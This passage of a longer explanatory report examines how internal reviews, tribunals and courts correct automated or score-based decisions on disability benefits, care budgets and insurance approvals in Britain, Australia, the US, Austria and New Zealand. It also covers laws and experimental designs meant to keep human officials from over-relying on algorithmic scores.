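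Since 2013, most claimants who disagree with such a decision have had to ask the DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to a tribunal. A different official looks at the case and can consider new evidence, so the process can be wider than the South African appeal was. In practice, its scope depends on whether the official looks for evidence or waits for the claimant to send it.

For a time, the department's performance measures gave officials little encouragement to look for mistakes. In 2017 the department disclosed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that one measure for reconsiderations was that 80 percent of original decisions should be upheld. In 2016–17, 87.5 percent were upheld. If 30 of every 100 disputed decisions were wrong, reviewers could meet the 80 percent target only by leaving at least 10 people with the wrong award. A charitable reading is that managers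 wanted first decisions to be good enough to survive a second look. The department later dropped the measure.

The rate at which reviewers change decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions were wrong. If reviewers change 25 decisions in 100, they may have found every error, or half of them. The rate can also rise because more claimants send medical letters, even if officials treat the first decision the same way as before. To learn how many errors reviewers miss, the department would need someone to reassess a random sample of the decisions they upheld.

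### When has a reconsideration taken place?

Because reconsideration comes before the tribunal, a claimant may be unable to appeal if the DWP refuses to carry one out. This happened to a man in *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (Wikeley, 2025). He objected to how the DWP had treated his housing costs when it changed his Universal Credit award. The DWP declined to issue a reconsideration notice because, it said, a "policy issue" was involved. The first tribunal then struck out his appeal because it thought it had no power to hear the case without a notice.

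The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, allowed his appeal in October 2025. Judge Wikeley held that the department's conduct could only mean that it had considered whether to revise the decision. The missing notice therefore did not stop him from appealing.

The Upper Tribunal used the same reasoning in *GB v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, another dispute about housing costs missing from a Universal Credit award. The department had been given a chance to reconsider and had confirmed that it did not want to change its decision. The Upper Tribunal treated the claimant as having been through mandatory reconsideration and sent her case to a new tribunal for an oral hearing.

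Both rulings help claimants, because an agency could otherwise block an appeal by not finishing its paperwork. But the legal question was only whether the department had considered changing its decision, not whether an official had looked at the evidence with an open mind. A reviewer who reads the first decision, agrees with it and closes the file has met the legal requirement.

### The case for internal review

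An internal review can still be the best remedy for many claimants. An official who already has the file can phone the claimant, learn a missing fact, and correct the score the same day, while a tribunal has to collect papers from both sides and schedule a hearing. Many errors are also simple to fix once someone asks the right question. In some Robodebt cases, a few payslips reduced or removed the debt. Sending all such cases to a judge would be wasteful.

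How much a review helps claimants depends on what the reviewer does with the case, because some people give up after a refusal. In an invented example, 100 claimants with wrong decisions all ask for a review. If reviewers only check the files, they might correct 20 decisions. If half of the remaining 80 claimants then give up, 40 people never get what they are owed. If reviewers phone each claimant and ask for the missing evidence, they might correct 60, and at the same dropout rate 20 people lose out. Some of the 100 would never have gone to a tribunal even if they could have gone directly, but the example shows how a quick review can leave more people without what they are owed.

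Claimants may also go without payments while the agency reconsiders. Some claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, an incapacity benefit, could receive payments while they appealed to a tribunal, but not during the mandatory reconsideration that came first. In *Connor* (2020), the High Court in London held that requiring those claimants to go through reconsideration before appealing was unlawful, because it disproportionately restricted their access to the tribunal.

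## What a tribunal or court can reopen

Claimants who have completed the agency's own review can usually take their case to an outside tribunal or court. A tribunal can correct a delegate who stayed too close to the A$60,000 package if it has the power to ask the woman with multiple sclerosis about her nights and then set the budget itself. But a court that can only review whether the delegate followed the law may have no grounds to change the decision.

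### The powers that matter

| Power | Narrow form | Broad form |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agency make a legal error? | What is the right decision? |
| Evidence | Only what the agency had | New letters, records and witnesses |
| Hearing | The reviewer reads the papers | The claimant answers questions |
| Remedy | Send the case back to the agency | Set a new award |
| The tool | Apply its rules as they stand | Reject its result, or strike down the rules behind it |

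In a fresh review (lawyers say "de novo"), the tribunal or court considers all the evidence and determines the right decision. Remittal means sending a case back for the agency to decide again.

A review for legal error will seldom catch anchoring. If the delegate never read the therapist's letter, a court may well hold that she ignored something the law required her to consider. If she read it but gave it too little weight, the court will usually not intervene unless the result is so unreasonable that no sensible official could have reached it. A decision to allow A$70,000 instead of A$90,000 is unlikely to be that unreasonable.

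A tribunal that decides a case afresh in an official's place normally has to apply the same rules as the official. If the rules say that 11 points means 18 hours of care, the tribunal can find that a claimant should have had 12 points, but it can't award 25 hours just because that seems fairer. A higher court may be able to strike down the rule, but it will rarely work out how many hours the claimant needs.

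### British disability benefit tribunals

A tribunal hearing a PIP appeal has most of the broad powers. The panel, normally a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability, decides which description fits the claimant for each activity and awards the points itself, but it cannot lower the eight-point threshold. In the epilepsy example, it could ask the woman whether anyone is with her when she cooks, learn about her sister, and award the missing points without sending the case back to the department.

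She can also bring new evidence. A letter written after the department's decision counts if it describes her condition at the time of that decision, as the Upper Tribunal's *MT v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* confirms. If her seizures have become more frequent since then, she has to report the change to the department instead.

From April to June 2026, tribunals ruled in the claimant's favour in 67 percent of the Personal Independence Payment appeals they decided at a hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The rate was 46 percent for Employment and Support Allowance and 45 percent for Universal Credit.

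The reasons for the PIP reversals are more informative than the rate. Davies (2024), in *Personal Independence Payment*, a minister's written answer to parliament, gives the main reason that the department recorded for each one:

| Main reason for the reversal | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Oral evidence | 75% | 50% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
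| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
| Other | 4% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

Almost none of the reversals in 2023 resulted from new documents. In more than a third, the panel changed the result because of what someone told it. In over half, it reached a different conclusion from the department on much the same facts, so correcting the record would not have helped most of those claimants.

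This is what we would expect if the department's officials gave the assessor's recommendation too much weight. They seldom depart from it. *DWP's own figures prove PIP decision making is a sham* reports figures that the department disclosed to the advice site Benefits and Work. Officials departed from at least one of the assessor's recommendations in 22,000 of 679,000 decisions between February 2023 and January 2024, or about 3 percent.

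But the two sets of figures don't prove that officials were anchored. Officials may have agreed with most of the reports for good reasons, and the 679,000 decisions include many that nobody disputed. The panel also includes a doctor, and two careful readers can disagree about whether someone cooks "safely". The department recorded only one reason per appeal, so if a panel believed a claimant's account and also read the report differently, the appeal is counted under only one of those reasons. Davies warns that the data are unpublished and should be treated with caution.

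The shift away from oral evidence may be partly due to a change in the department's reviews. In 2019 it began phoning some claimants for more evidence during mandatory reconsideration, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December, according to the statistical bulletin *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). If the calls settled cases where hearing from the claimant was enough to change the decision, fewer such cases would have reached a tribunal. The pandemic disrupted hearings soon afterwards, so the calls are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

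### When the claimant isn't heard

A panel can decide an appeal on the papers, without anyone questioning the claimant about their circumstances. The original panel in *CTM v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* did so, but called the lack of oral evidence "unfortunate". One argument in the later appeal to the Upper Tribunal was that a panel must explain why it can decide fairly without a hearing, even if both sides have agreed not to have one.

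Some claimants choose a paper decision without understanding the alternatives. In the Upper Tribunal case *MM v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, an official email told the claimant that she could phone to ask for a telephone hearing but would have to give reasons. It didn't mention that she could ask for a video hearing.

A hearing can also fail to draw out the facts. In *CH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal cautioned panels against asking closed questions of vulnerable people who may find it hard to elaborate. The woman with epilepsy might answer yes to "Can you cook a meal?" but would be more likely to mention the sister if asked "What happens when you cook?"

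If the first panel makes a legal error, the claimant can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which often sends the case back. In *JB v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)*, for example, Judge Wikeley set aside the first decision and ordered a new panel to reconsider the case at an oral hearing. The Upper Tribunal's *TM v SSWP (PIP)* (2026) states that the new panel is not bound by the earlier decision and may reach the same result or a different one. Sending a case back can work well in this system because the new panel can question the claimant and decide for itself how many points to award.

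### Australian disability plans and the new budget method

Remittal may achieve much less under the planning system Australia is introducing for the NDIS. Under the old system, a plan's budget reflects the particular supports the agency accepts as reasonable and necessary. If the woman with multiple sclerosis appeals, the Administrative Review Tribunal can consider whether she needs someone in the house at night and, if so, add the cost to her plan.

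The new system replaces that approach with a support needs assessment and a budget method set out in rules, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Public consultation on NFP discussion paper*. An assessor from the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, meets the participant to discuss her daily life, needs and preferences, and submits a report. The agency then uses the report to set a total funding amount, as the department's *New framework planning* explains. Part of the money may be reserved for a stated purpose, and she can spend the flexible part on any NDIS supports. An existing plan continues until the agency makes a new one.

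The method for converting a report into dollars was still unclear during the consultation in early 2026. PWDA (2026), a national organisation of people with disability, complained that the government had not detailed possible changes to the method or made clear how replacement assessments would work. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, said that the assessment tool had not yet been tested for validity with autistic people. In June 2026 the NDIS still described the rules as under development.

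Participants keep the right to an internal review and then an appeal to the tribunal, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026). But the tribunal will not be able to alter the total, according to a Guardian report cited in *They calling it Robo Plan*, an article on the disability services site MyCareSpace. A participant who disagreed with the total would mainly have to ask for a reassessment with the same tool, which is based on a questionnaire called I-CAN.

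That account is second-hand and describes the plans as they stood before the rules were complete, so it is not a reliable guide to the law in December 2026. The official material confirms the route to the tribunal, but it remains uncertain whether the tribunal, when reviewing a new-style budget, can replace the assessor's findings, set a different total, or only order another assessment.

Even a power to set a new total might have little effect, because Australian tribunals normally decide in the official's place and under the same rules. If those rules prescribe how an assessment becomes a budget, the tribunal may be able to correct the assessment but would still have to apply the method. When the government introduced the legislation, PIAC (2024), a legal advocacy centre, warned that the legislation gave the minister significant power over the budget method and how assessments are conducted,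 with limited parliamentary oversight.

### Why the same tool can give the same answer

Suppose the tribunal decides that A$60,000 is too low for the woman with multiple sclerosis but can only send her case back to the agency. If the agency just reruns the calculation, her total will stay the same, even though the agency will have done what the tribunal required.

A new assessment helps if the first assessor recorded something wrongly. The man who lost 14 hours of care because an assessor coded his eating as 1 instead of 2 has a true total of 12 points, just enough for the higher class. On the earlier assumptions about coding errors, a new assessment has about a 74 percent chance of giving him the 32 hours. Otherwise, he would lose again because the new assessor made a different mistake.

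If the tool leaves out the need, a new assessment won't help. Suppose the questionnaire asks whether the woman can get out of bed but not how often she needs help at night. A second assessor could record every answer correctly and the tool could still produce A$60,000.

The tribunal could make remittal more useful by stating what the agency must do differently. It might order the assessor to record that the partner has moved out, if the form has a place for that. *FOI 51226 Document 1*, published by Right to Know, explains that amendments to section 32L of the NDIS legislation require the assessment to consider a person's needs as a whole, including living arrangements. An assessment that ignored the partner's departure would therefore be open to challenge. But if the method gives the change no weight, the total will stay the same even when the form records it.

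### Refusals that nobody appeals

A high overturn rate shows that many of the people who appealed had a good case. It is much weaker evidence about those who did not appeal, as figures from American health insurance show.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. For many treatments, doctors need the insurer's approval in advance, and insurers increasingly use software, including AI, to review the requests. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed. The data don't show which refusals involved an algorithm.

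For every 1,000 refusals:

appealed = 1,000 × 0.115 = 115

reversed = 115 × 0.807 ≈ 93

appealed but upheld = 115 − 93 = 22

never appealed = 1,000 − 115 = 885

It is tempting to conclude that about 80 percent of refusals are wrong, but that assumes the 885 resemble the 115. If *u* is the share of the 885 that an appeal would have reversed, the share of all refusals that would not survive an appeal is:

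(93 + 885*u*) ÷ 1,000

The answer is 9.3 percent if none of the 885 would have been reversed, about 54 percent if half would have been, and 97.8 percent if all would have been. The appeal figures are compatible with any of these.

The 93 reversed refusals were not necessarily all mistakes by the insurer. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. An insurer that refused such a request and approved it once the documents arrived may have been right both times, although the patient still had to wait. Some of the 22 upheld refusals may also have been wrong. Nobody appeals against an approval, so the figures leave out treatments that an insurer approved but should have refused.

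There is some evidence against the simple idea that people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would make the unappealed refusals sounder than the appealed ones. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed refusals every year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the reversal rate should have fallen. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 percent of its refusals, the lowest share of any large insurer, and also had the lowest success rate, 51 percent. But insurers refuse different treatments for different reasons, so these comparisons can't show what would have happened to the 885 unappealed refusals if people had appealed them.

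A patient might not appeal because her doctor suggested another treatment that works just as well, because she is too ill to do the paperwork, or because she doesn't know that she can. The first reason has nothing to do with whether the refusal was right, and the other two may be most common among people who badly needed the treatment. To learn the true error rate, somebody would have to decide a random sample of the 885 cases again.

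British figures have the same gap. Claimants appealed against 7 percent of initial PIP decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025, and tribunals overturned 3 percent of all such decisions at a hearing, according to *Personal Independence Payment*. Of every 100 people who completed a mandatory reconsideration of one of these decisions, 16 had their award changed and 34 lodged an appeal. At least 50 got no change and did not appeal, though a few of the more recent claimants may still appeal. Some will have accepted that the department was right and others must have been tired or afraid of a hearing, but the statistics do not separate these groups.

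The department also changed its decision before the hearing in 19 percent of those appeals, and in 45 percent of appeals over reviews of existing awards. This spares a claimant the wait for a hearing, but the new decision ends her appeal even if it gives her less than a panel might have, a problem that Disability Rights UK (2023) describes. A claimant who needs the money may not want to start again to get the rest.

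The prospect of an outside review may change how carefully an agency checks its own decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Private Medicaid plans and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed standard refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid and 43 percent in the marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the automatic review helps explain the difference. That is a reasonable guess, but the effect has not been measured, and the three groups also differ in their patients and treatments. The 67 percent is not comparable with the 80.7 percent for 2024, which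 covers more insurers and includes urgent requests.

### Whether payments continue

An appeal is much harder to pursue if the claimant has nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments before giving her a hearing. The state had offered a full hearing afterwards, but the court reasoned that someone with no other income might be unable to survive until then, let alone gather evidence. It also held that she must be able to speak to the decision-maker in person and challenge the evidence against her. The decision had to rest on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and an official would struggle to meet that requirement by citing a score that nobody there could explain.

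Six years later, the court limited this protection. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after the agency considered a questionnaire and medical reports. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court held that he was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped, and set out three things to weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
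- what the safeguard would cost the government

The court thought that Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It also thought that a hearing would add less, since disability decisions relied mainly on medical reports. The British data give some reason to doubt the second point, because oral evidence was the main reason for 37 percent of PIP reversals in 2023. However, PIP has a different test, and the figure covers only cases that had already gone to appeal.

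The judges in *Mathews* also faced the selection problem. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on which decisions the two sides counted, and the court said that such figures rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well.

The *Mathews* test can favour claimants when an agency introduces a faulty formula, because the formula raises the risk of error and a claimant may lose help with washing and eating. Under current Medicaid rules, people who already receive a service can generally keep it during an appeal if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect, although the state may try to recover the cost if they lose. A first-time applicant whom the software rejects usually has no service to keep.

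PIP claimants have less protection. The department's decision normally stands until somebody changes it, so a claimant whose award has ended receives no PIP while she appeals. Kinnock's *Written questions on Personal Independence Payments* reproduces an old answer in which a minister said the government had not assessed paying a basic rate during appeals. Claimants who win normally receive the arrears, but the cases that tribunals closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. About 129,000 social security appeals were open at the end of June, 63 percent more than a year earlier, though the official count may be about 5,000 too high.

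### Whether one win helps anyone else

If the woman with epilepsy wins her PIP appeal, she gets her award, but the next claimant whose sister stands beside her at the stove may still get 2 points. A first-level tribunal's decision does not bind other panels or the department in later cases. The same would be true of an Australian tribunal that corrected one person's assessment but left the budget method alone.

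A higher court can change the result for many people by deciding what a rule means. In July 2019, the UK Supreme Court ruled in another case known as *MM*, about the points for help in dealing with other people. It held that prompting can count as "social support" if it comes from someone trained or experienced in helping people in social situations. The DWP then searched its past PIP claims for people the ruling affected, so claimants who had never appealed could benefit. It published the results in May 2026, almost seven years after the ruling (Timms, 2026).

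A court can also stop an agency from using a tool, as the Arkansas judge did. Such an order affects everyone whose award the tool sets, but the agency may be able to use the tool again after correcting the legal fault.

Ordinary appeal wins could still improve later decisions if the agency studied them. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, tribunals began adding a summary of their reasons to decision notices in 2013 so that the DWP could see where its decisions needed improvement. The report found that the department was not collecting meaningful feedback from the notices. Ministers say the department does learn from appeals. Timms (2025), in *Personal Independence Payment*, accepted that the overturn rate was high and said the department regularly gathered feedback from the officials it sends to hearings. But an earlier answer from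 January 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, described that feedback as local and case by case, with no plans to combine and publish it.

The department has both the points the assessor recommended and the points the panel awarded, so it could compare them for each activity. If panels kept raising the cooking score for people with epilepsy, the comparison would show that assessors were asking the wrong question or misreading the answer. A few officials' notes from separate hearings would probably not show this.

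## Rules and designs meant to keep the human judgment independent

A tribunal can correct a decision only after a claimant has lost money and made the effort to appeal. Some laws try to prevent the mistake by requiring that a person really make the decision. A real human decision has proved hard to define, and most tests of designs that might produce one have taken place outside welfare offices.

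### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and laws that permit such decisions with safeguards. An agency could read "solely" to mean that one click by an official exempts a decision from the article.

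The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) rejected much of that reading in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person might get no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

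The ruling relied on how often the bank refused people with low scores. The German court that referred the case had described low scores as leading to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A similar refusal rate at a welfare office could mislead a judge about the score's influence, because officials may reach most of the same decisions from the file alone.

### Austria's job-seeker algorithm

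Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to require its advisers to use a program called AMAS from January 2021. AMAS calculated each job seeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period, and sorted people into groups with a high, medium or low chance. The low group could still get 90 to 95 percent of the available support, but not expensive specialist training. The calculation did not include motivation, debt, addiction or housing. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the job seeker and then decide on the group themselves.

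The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, mainly because no law clearly allowed it. The authority also argued that advisers with little time might routinely adopt the result. A lower court lifted the ban that December because it found that the advisers had the final say.

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that the advisers' final say did not settle the question, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. Training and guidelines might show that AMAS was not the only basis for a decision, but AMAS could still be the decisive one. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the result or how much weight they would give to anything else.

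On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the safeguards that persuaded the judges. Advisers always interviewed the person first, and could see why the program had chosen that person's group. If they changed the group, the software could not change it back. Each office had an ombudsman for complaints, and managers could check whether advisers were routinely accepting results. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still file an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

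These are sensible safeguards, and they go further than Poland's, where the software warned counsellors that the ministry could see each change. But the court found "no indications" that advisers would treat the result as decisive despite their instructions, which is not the same as evidence that they would not. Polish counsellors could also change a profile, and they changed 0.58 percent of them. Records from the AMAS pilot, which began in late 2018, might have shown how often Austrian advisers departed from the result, but the AMS deleted all its AMAS data in autumn 2020 because of the ban. The head of the AMS says it will not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

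A finding that a human made the decision can also deprive the claimant of an explanation. The GDPR right to an explanation of the logic involved applies only to automated decisions, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed in a credit case. Stronger evidence of human involvement therefore reduces what an agency has to explain about the score under that right, even though the official saw the score.

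### The AI Act and the British test

The EU's AI Act will apply to many such tools whether or not an official makes the final decision. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A 2026 amending law postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits.

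Knowing about automation bias may not help officials much when they have too many plans to finish in a week. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts the duty to address this bias mainly on providers, although its causes also lie in how and where an agency uses the system. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging, despite the harm that caused.

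Britain changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, with tighter limits when they use sensitive information such as health data. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

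"Meaningful" is a better word than "solely" because it excludes a token signature. But the Act does not specify how much time, information or freedom an official needs, and leaves ministers to add detail in regulations. For example, whether DWP staff are meaningfully involved in Universal Credit reviews could depend on whether they know why the model flagged a claim for review.

### New Zealand's automated benefit decisions

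New Zealand instead allows decisions without a human and promises human involvement afterwards. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed in late May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that let parliament skip public submissions. It became an Act on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026). The Ministry of Social Development can now approve an automated system to make any decision under the provisions the law specifies.

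The minister said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the ministry would automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. But the ministry's own standard, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), allows it to automate discretionary decisions once somebody has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risks. The standard defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement", without defining "substantial".

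The standard is stronger on reviews. A human must carry them out, with the power to correct the decision and to consider facts that the software did not. Provided that reviewers have time to use these powers, this is a much better starting point than the rules that the High Court struck down in South Africa, which prevented the grant tribunal from receiving new evidence.

Since 1 July, the ministry has used automation to review two benefits for people raising children whose parents can't. According to the New Zealand Gazette, the system continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if she does not reply in time. The ministry's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), says staff must look at a case in such reviews when, for example, a person reports a change or has declared no change in income or certain costs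 for three years. They don't have to look before the system suspends someone for not replying. A grandmother who misses the notice because she is in hospital could lose the payment before any official considers why she didn't reply.

CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) argues that a system built to save money will tend to refuse people. The ministry expects a wider package to save about NZ$158 million over five years, but it attributes only NZ$20.5 million of that to this Act, all from a change in the rules for children who turn 18. The group also objects that the ministry can rewrite the standard without parliament. It can, but it must consult the Privacy Commissioner and now the Human Rights Commissioner. The Privacy Commissioner's office was still concerned about how broad the new power is.

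The Public Service Association (2026), the union for state employees, says job cuts have left too few staff to monitor the automation. The union has an interest in making this claim, but the promised reviews do require staff. The Law Commission is now reviewing automated decisions across government.

The Australian Senate has passed a bill requiring the aged care tool to support assessors' judgment and not replace it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A separate government bill would instead let computers make "evaluative determinations" about the NDIS, meaning decisions that call for discretion or judgment.

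### Judging before seeing the score

An agency could ask the NDIS delegate to write down her own figure before the software shows her the A$60,000 package. If she writes A$90,000 and lowers it after seeing the package, she at least has to notice that she is changing her mind. The agency would also learn how much weight she gives the package.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?*, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for problems in animals' X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some recorded a provisional answer before they saw the tool's findings, and the others saw the findings from the start. Those who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they also asked for a colleague's opinion less often. The extra step didn't make them slower.

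A later trial found a smaller difference. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and an AI system that offered its opinion either before or after their own assessment. Average accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, a gap that could be due to chance. Clinicians with ordinary reference tools scored 75 percent. The AI alone scored about 90 percent, so these clinicians had little to gain from being more independent of it. A welfare agency would see a different result if its algorithm's scores were inaccurate.

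Deciding before seeing the score can also make people reluctant to change their minds. Douglas County's child protection teams opened the score last and almost never changed a decision. A delegate who has to name a figure before seeing one may start from last year's budget, which is another anchor. She would probably do better to write down the help the woman needs at night and cost it before looking at the package.

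### Reflection, time and training

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make a meal healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation with the advice did. But participants liked them less, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. Office staff who dislike such a prompt will probably learn to click through it.

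More time seems to help a little. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, whose work Collins criticised, online workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction, and they rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions when they had longer. Welfare work is very different from this task, so the result may not carry over. A Polish counsellor with five minutes for an interview may be short of time, but an extra ten minutes will help her only if she spends it on the case and the file contains something the score missed.

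The Austrian court relied heavily on training, but a recent trial with doctors gives some reason to doubt that training is enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9 percent, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the wrong advice, but it did not prevent it.

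### Hidden scores, visible inputs and second readers

None of these experiments can tell an agency how its own officials behave. It could find out by hiding the score in a random share of cases, as in Grimon and Mills's trial. Suppose officials stop 30 percent of claims without the score and the agency wants to detect a rise to 35 percent with it. The usual formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the 5 percent significance level, is:

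cases in each group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (difference)² = 16 × 0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400

where *p* is the average of the two rates. A national benefits agency might handle that many cases in a day, but a small county could need years. To learn whether the score improves decisions as well as changing them, the agency would also need later outcomes, or a second decision on a sample of the same files.

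The agency could also plant test files for invented claimants whose scores contain a known error. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. No real claimant gets a false score this way, and the agency knows which errors officials should have caught. The test files have to look ordinary, or officials will learn to recognise them.

Showing officials the inputs should help most when they can check them. Allegheny's workers could see the family's history on another screen, which helped them catch scores that were too low. But in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people who were shown how a simple model of flat prices worked were worse at spotting its large mistakes on unusual flats, seemingly because they had too much to look at. For the delegate, a line reading "live-in carer: yes, recorded 2023" next to the therapist's letter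 would probably be more useful than the package's full formula.

An agency can make overrides easier by no longer requiring a justification or a supervisor's approval. The labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that even a little extra effort discourages corrections. But easier overrides won't remove the protection from blame that officials get by following the score, which seems to have swayed Kentucky's bail judges. An agency might instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those in which the official accepted the score, so that careless acceptance would also carry some risk.

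A second official could decide a sample of cases without seeing the score or the first decision. If the delegate awarded A$70,000 and her colleague independently reached A$90,000, the agency would know to review the case. The Dutch breast screening results suggest that a blind second reading can help. But it doubles the work on each sampled case, so an agency is more likely to use it to check quality than to require it for every decision.

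### What more independence costs

Most of these designs make people follow the score less often. That is useful only if they stop following it in the right cases. Suppose officials who at first disagree with a score go on to follow it 90 percent of the time when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. A prompt to reflect lowers these figures to 80 and 35 percent. If the score is right in a share *p* of the disagreements:

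errors prevented = 0.15 × (1 − *p*)

errors caused = 0.10 × *p*

The prompt prevents as many errors as it causes when *p*, the share of disagreements in which the score is right, is 0.6. If the score is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the prompt prevents 3 errors and causes 8. If it is right in 40, the prompt prevents 9 and causes 4. An agency that doesn't know how accurate its score is can't tell whether the prompt is an improvement.

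The kind of error matters as well as the number. If the 3 errors prevented would have cut off people's care and the 8 caused are small overpayments, the prompt may still be worth having, provided that losing care is at least about 2.7 times as bad as an overpayment (8 ÷ 3). But more independence also brings back some of the inconsistency between officials that a common score reduces.

People may already give good advice too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants responded too little to AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. However, fact-checking questions have verifiable answers. A program that sets care budgets could be very confident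 in the wrong budget for a woman whose partner moved out last month, because its data don't show that he has left.

### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who also ran the loan experiment with Chen, thinks rules requiring human oversight do harm themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies still give agencies a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. Green would instead make an agency show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is appropriate and evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case for using it.

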